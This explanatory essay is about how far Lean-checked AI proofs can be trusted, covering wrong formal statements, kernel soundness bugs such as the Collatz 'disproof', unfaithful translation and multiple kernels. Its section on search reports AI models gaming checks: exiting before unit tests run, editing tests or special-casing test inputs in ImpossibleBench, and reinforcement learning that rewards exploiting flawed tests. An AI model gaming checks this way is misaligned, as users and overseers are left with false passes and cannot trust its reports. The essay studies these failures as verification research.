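Proofs in ordinary language need human readers if nobody formalizes them. The second round of First Proof needed thirty expert referees. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the organizers would have to repeat the refereeing for every new system they tested.

Software has a different problem, because nobody may have written down what the program should do. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, gives a small example. Three leading models all wrote the obvious Python translation of a C function that adds one to a whole number. But C stores these numbers in a limited range and does not define what happens when a program adds one to the largest of them, whereas Python returns a larger number. The original programmer may have known that such large inputs would never occur,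 or may have relied on what a particular compiler did with them. Until someone finds out which, there is no specification to check the translation against.

The same article describes a crash in Vendetect, the firm's tool for detecting copied code. A user asked Claude to fix the crash, and Claude attributed it to a recursive function, which it rewrote. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool no longer found any copied code. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the user's Mac treated as the same name. The new version failed the firm's existing unit tests, so the reviewer rejected it. If the specification had required only that the program not crash on that input, even a sound checker would have accepted Claude's fix.

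## What a passed check still leaves open

A program checks an output against a specification, but the specification may differ from what the user meant, or the program may have a bug. A mathematician who uses Lean can therefore end up with a valid proof of the wrong theorem, or with an invalid proof that Lean accepted by mistake. These problems need different remedies, because even a flawless proof-checking kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and reading the theorem can't reveal a bug in the kernel.

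### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, sets out what readers should ask before they believe a theorem because Lean accepted its proof. They should start by asking whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. The post's example is a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that amounts to

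$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3$$

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive integers. A Lean version stated for all natural numbers looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still compiles it, since compiling a statement checks only that it is well formed, not whether it is true.

People would soon notice this mistake, since every attempt to prove the statement would fail. But some systems can settle a conjecture by proving either it or its negation, as in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. Such a system would quickly find a valid disproof of this statement, but the disproof would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

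A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately put such a mistake into a statement of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The altered statement uses this kind of subtraction in place of the equation $p + q = n$. In effect, it requires two primes with $p + q - n = 0$, and 3 and 3 satisfy this for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six kernel checks run by an online version of Comparator. Of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, only 6 actually equals 3 + 3.

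Karazoupis set out to mislead, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens by accident. Contradictory assumptions have a similar effect. If a file assumes that a number is both below 3 and above 5, any conclusion follows. Rute (2025) warned on Lean's discussion forum that something as simple as inconsistent variables placed before the theorem could make an AI-written proof look believable, but added that such cases had been rare so far.

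### Statements that depend on thousands of lines

Someone who knows Lean can check a statement of Fermat's theorem in a minute, because it uses only whole numbers and powers. Other statements involve objects that Mathlib doesn't yet define. Xena gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry. A proposed Lean statement of the conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

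The classification of finite simple groups is a larger case. It lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups: several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in 2026. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Only about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, but that is still a lot to read. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

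The post calls Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a typo had replaced one sporadic group with some other group, the list would be missing a simple group, so the theorem would be false and no proof of it could exist. This reasoning doesn't cover errors that make the theorem weaker. If the definition of "simple" had an extra condition that excluded some groups, the list would still include all the rest, and Lean would accept a proof.

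The Lean code may also cover a result other than the paper's main theorem. OpenAI's October release included 290 results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Xena considers the corollary impressive and notes that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem. But anyone who had heard only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covered its main theorem.

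Once readers are satisfied with the statement, they should check whether the code compiles, which can be hard. In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines. The Xena post's author tried to compile it at Anthropic's request, ran out of memory, and declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Readers also need to know which axioms the proof uses and whether the kernel accepted all of it. Comparator checks both. The post's author has no reason to think that OpenAI's results would fail such tests, but by November nobody had run the tests systematically.

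### What a Lean proof shows about the paper

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper came with a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Lean has not checked the paper itself, because a model can prove the same theorem in Lean by a different argument.

Their simplest example is the claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof based on the wrong factorization, $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x = 0$, where the original expression equals 1. Asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a proof that used the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean accepted this proof, which showed that the theorem was true, but the written proof was still wrong.

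Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds an equation's solution and the solution's first $m$ derivatives using the first $m+4$ derivatives of the input. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs $m+5$ derivatives, and the last of these can be huge even when the others are small. The other mismatch is in an estimate of the fluid's pressure. The Lean version proves a different bound in a different way, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

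None of this casts doubt on the theorem, because Lean's kernel checked a complete proof that needed only the weaker estimates. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code establishes the theorem but does not rule out errors in the paper, though they don't claim that it contains any. A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work can rely on the version with $m+5$ derivatives, but has to check the paper's proof before using the version with $m+4$.

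The drift occurs because the model revises its proof until Lean accepts it, and no step compares its reasoning with the paper's. If the written proof contains a false step, the model can succeed only by departing from it. The model may also depart from a correct proof when another route is easier. For the pressure estimate, the paper cites a theorem from the literature, while the Lean proof instead uses a special case that is easy to prove.

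Translating the finished Lean proof back into English would give readers an account of an argument that Lean has checked. Bastounis and colleagues object that this translation could be unfaithful too. Somebody would therefore have to compare it with the code, but it would still be a better starting point than a paper whose argument Lean has not checked.

### How hard faithful translation is

Bastounis and colleagues also make a much stronger claim, that faithful translation of mathematical prose is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts with a textbook that picks a polynomial $p$ with whole-number coefficients. The book defines $N$ as the smallest natural number $n$ for which the equation

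$$p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$. It then sets $r = 1/(N+1)$ and remarks that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if $N$ exists.

If $p = x_1 + x_2 - n$, the equation always has the solution $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$, so no such $N$ exists, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. But Mathlib's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean accepts a translation that uses this function, which gives $N = 0$ and $r = 1$.

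To avoid this mistake in every case, a translator has to decide whether

$$\exists n\;\; \forall x_1, \dots, x_k \;\; p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) \neq 0$$

For a single $n$, a program can search for a solution and stop when it finds one, but if there is none, the search never ends. No program can decide for every equation whether a solution exists. This is as hard as the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve that problem in general. Asking whether any $n$ lacks a solution adds a second endless search, over the values of $n$. Bastounis and colleagues prove that when $k$ is at least 9, no program can always answer this question, even if it could look up the answer to every case of the halting problem.

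Adding further layers of "there is" and "for every" produces a harder version of the question for each level of a hierarchy. The level is the number of nested limits a computation needs to reach the answer. A translator that handled every version would have to solve problems above any finite level, which is what "harder than any computational problem" means here.

The proof assumes a translator that never makes a mistake and always either gives a faithful translation or states that none is possible. The limit doesn't apply to a translator that can also reply "I can't tell." People can't decide every such question either, so mathematicians prove that a number exists before they use it. A translator could require the same proof, or list the number's existence as an assumption of the theorem. Like the diagonalization proofs about hallucination, this proof shows that some failures are unavoidable,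 but not how often a system will fail on ordinary papers.

In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that its AI agents had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. Meta's paper claimed that the agents had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but a user who went through them could not find one without a fatal error. Another user found that the system had proved only the parts of an algebraic geometry book that were already in Mathlib. These comments cover only a small part of the project, but Meta had used other AI models to check that the translations were faithful, and those checks missed the errors.

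### The Collatz "disproof"

In the summer of 2026, the kernel itself turned out to have bugs. The best-known one was found through the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. The conjecture is that repeating this procedure reaches 1 from every positive whole number. Starting from 6, for example, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no "sorry", and the kernel accepted it.

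In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, writes that Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of "False" on July 28. False is Lean's name for a statement that can never hold. Every other statement follows from it, so anyone with such a proof could "prove" both the Collatz conjecture and its negation. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day.

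The kernel had skipped a check when processing one complicated kind of definition. This was a programming mistake, not a flaw in the theory behind Lean. People writing ordinary proofs could not have triggered it by accident, because the part of Lean that reads their files would have rejected the faulty definition. Kumar's code sent the definition straight to the kernel. Comparator offered no protection because it relies on the same kernel (Lean, 2026).

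The proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, since fixed. Where the kernel skipped its check, the proof had an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had ported that part of the code.

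This was one of several bugs found that summer, many of them with the help of AI. Three days before Kumar's file appeared, Lean's developers released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol and which did not affect Comparator (Lean, 2026). After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes. Nanoda had caught all of them, and Lean's developers fixed them.

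Bugs in the software around the kernel can also make an invalid proof appear to pass. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in Lean's text handling that made Lean show check marks next to a tiny, nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The security firm found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The flaw was not in the kernel, and later versions of Lean fix it.

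*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that both human readers and Claude could tell that Kumar's proof was a cheat. The post also describes a bet on whether a false "proof" will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year. It is easier to imagine reviewers missing the problem in a proof of 13 million lines, which no person will read in full.

### Search finds the flaws

A flaw that affects one attempt in ten million would hardly matter to a mathematician who writes a few proofs a year. It matters much more to a system that makes millions of attempts and keeps whatever passes. Let $g$ be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and $b$ the chance that it passes without being correct. By the same reasoning as for the precision ceiling, the chance that an accepted answer is wrong is

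$$\frac{b}{g+b}$$

The table shows the result when $b$ is one in ten million.

| Chance that an attempt is correct and passes | Chance that the accepted answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 50% |
| Zero | 100% |

The danger is therefore greatest on the hardest problems, where people most want an AI's help. If a conjecture is false, the bottom row applies, and a search for a proof can only fail or produce a wrong answer that passes the check.

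The same formula applies to a badly written specification, where $b$ may be far larger. The loophole in the altered Goldbach statement takes one step to exploit, since 3 and 3 always work, whereas the real conjecture has been open since 1742. A system that looks for any proof of the altered statement will find the easy one first, whether or not it represents the difference between that statement and the real conjecture.

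Training can raise $b$ further. Suppose that, during reinforcement learning, seven of eight attempts at a hard problem fail and the eighth passes by exploiting a flaw in the test. Only the eighth earns a reward, so the model becomes more likely to exploit the flaw again. In his slides on Lean, de Moura argues for a trustworthy kernel by quoting the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors".

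Coding models have passed tests without doing the task they were given. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a reasoning model in training had learned to make a program exit before the unit tests ran, which the grading software counted as a pass. Later that year, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured such behavior with a benchmark called ImpossibleBench. They changed the tests for existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. A model could then pass only by breaking the instructions, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that recognized the test inputs. In one version of the software-repair tasks, GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the time. Models almost never passed when they could not see the tests.

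Some programs pass weak tests without exploiting them. The function from Stroebl and colleagues' study that turned 2.5 into 2 probably had an ordinary bug, as did Claude's rewrite of Vendetect. A user who accepts whatever passes gets a wrong program whether it has a bug or exploits the tests, but the remedy differs. A few more tests may catch an ordinary bug, while a model that can read the new tests may write code to satisfy those as well.

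Proof agents do not seem to have started exploiting bugs in proof checkers on their own. Breitner, who works on Lean, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) having seen no agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to, and describes the apparent exceptions as publicity stunts. Lean's kernel is a smaller target than a typical set of unit tests, and the kernel bugs that de Moura describes required special code. But the models that found those bugs for Lean's developers could find others during a proof search, and the absence of known cases is weaker evidence when the proofs are too long to read.

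### Several kernels

Lean's developers recommend checking important proofs with more than one kernel, and the version they released in October 2026 makes this easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a single command that exports a finished project and checks it again in a sandbox, away from the code that produced it. With a stricter setting, the command also runs four other kernels and a version of the official one that stops if something corrupts its memory.

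One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any set of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, a structure in which they all hold. No such structure can make False true, so con-leche's checking method can't accept a proof of False. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz "disproof". Con-leche also executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when it checks Mathlib, so having this proof doesn't require a slower kernel.

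The consistency proof relies on the set theory being consistent and on the official Lean kernel having checked the proof correctly. It also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed.

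Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that extra checkers are the right answer. Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote just after the Collatz episode that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the mistakes from Selsam's search. Those mistakes came from deliberate testing rather than from a false proof that someone had believed, so Paulson's remark may still hold, but the result shows that a second checker can help. Paulson would rather make kernels smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated definitions, whereas some other systems derive such definitions outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the derivation can't produce a contradiction. Lean's developers now seem to agree in part, since they are also working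 on simpler kernels.

Adding more kernels helps only if their bugs differ. Lean4lean would not have caught the Collatz "disproof" because it shared the official kernel's bug, and the old nanoda missed it because of a different bug. An attacker can look for a proof that exploits a different bug in each checker, so multiplying the checkers' failure rates would understate the risk that they all accept a false proof. The Lean Kernel Arena, where Breitner counted 36 checkers in December, runs checkers on invalid proofs to find such bugs early, but its tests can cover only the kinds of mistake that someone has already thought of.

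The size of formal proofs and libraries is becoming a problem too. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Mathlib, which people built over nine years, has 2.5 million lines and more than 100,000 definitions. Anthropic's system wrote the 13 million lines of its Fermat proof in 11 days. De Moura mentions one project with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion, and says that external kernels, as currently run, can't handle projects of that size.

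### Comparing and reading statements

Running more kernels doesn't help if the theorem statement is wrong, as the altered Goldbach statement showed. Comparator addresses part of this problem by comparing the proved statement with a trusted copy. According to Lean's documentation for Comparator, only one of the two kernels has to be correct if nanoda is also switched on. After the July episode, the public online version began running nanoda by default. Lean's later release notes describe more kernel bugs that could have made Comparator accept invalid proofs when it ran without an external checker.

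Comparator stops an agent from changing the theorem by comparing it with a trusted copy, but if that copy is wrong, a proof of the wrong statement will pass. For an old conjecture that experts have already stated in Lean, the trusted copy may be very reliable. For a new paper, the same model often writes both the statement and the proof, so there is nothing independent to compare with until a person has read the statement.

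Reading is the only one of these defences that can show whether a theorem is the one people wanted. The reader needs to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on, which is far less work than reading the proof. Taylor needed little training to check the statements in his own papers, but he already knew what they were supposed to mean. For the classification of finite simple groups, a reader would need to read 5,600 lines and know the sporadic groups well.

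People also overlook details, such as the zero in the formal version of Fermat's theorem, so it helps to try a definition on cases with known answers. Evaluating the altered Goldbach condition at 20 exposes the trick, since it accepts 3 and 3, which add up to 6. For definitions that a computer can't evaluate, a reader can ask for Lean proofs of facts that should follow from them, such as the known size of each sporadic group. A wrong definition may still pass all of these tests, but only if it agrees with the right one in every case tried.
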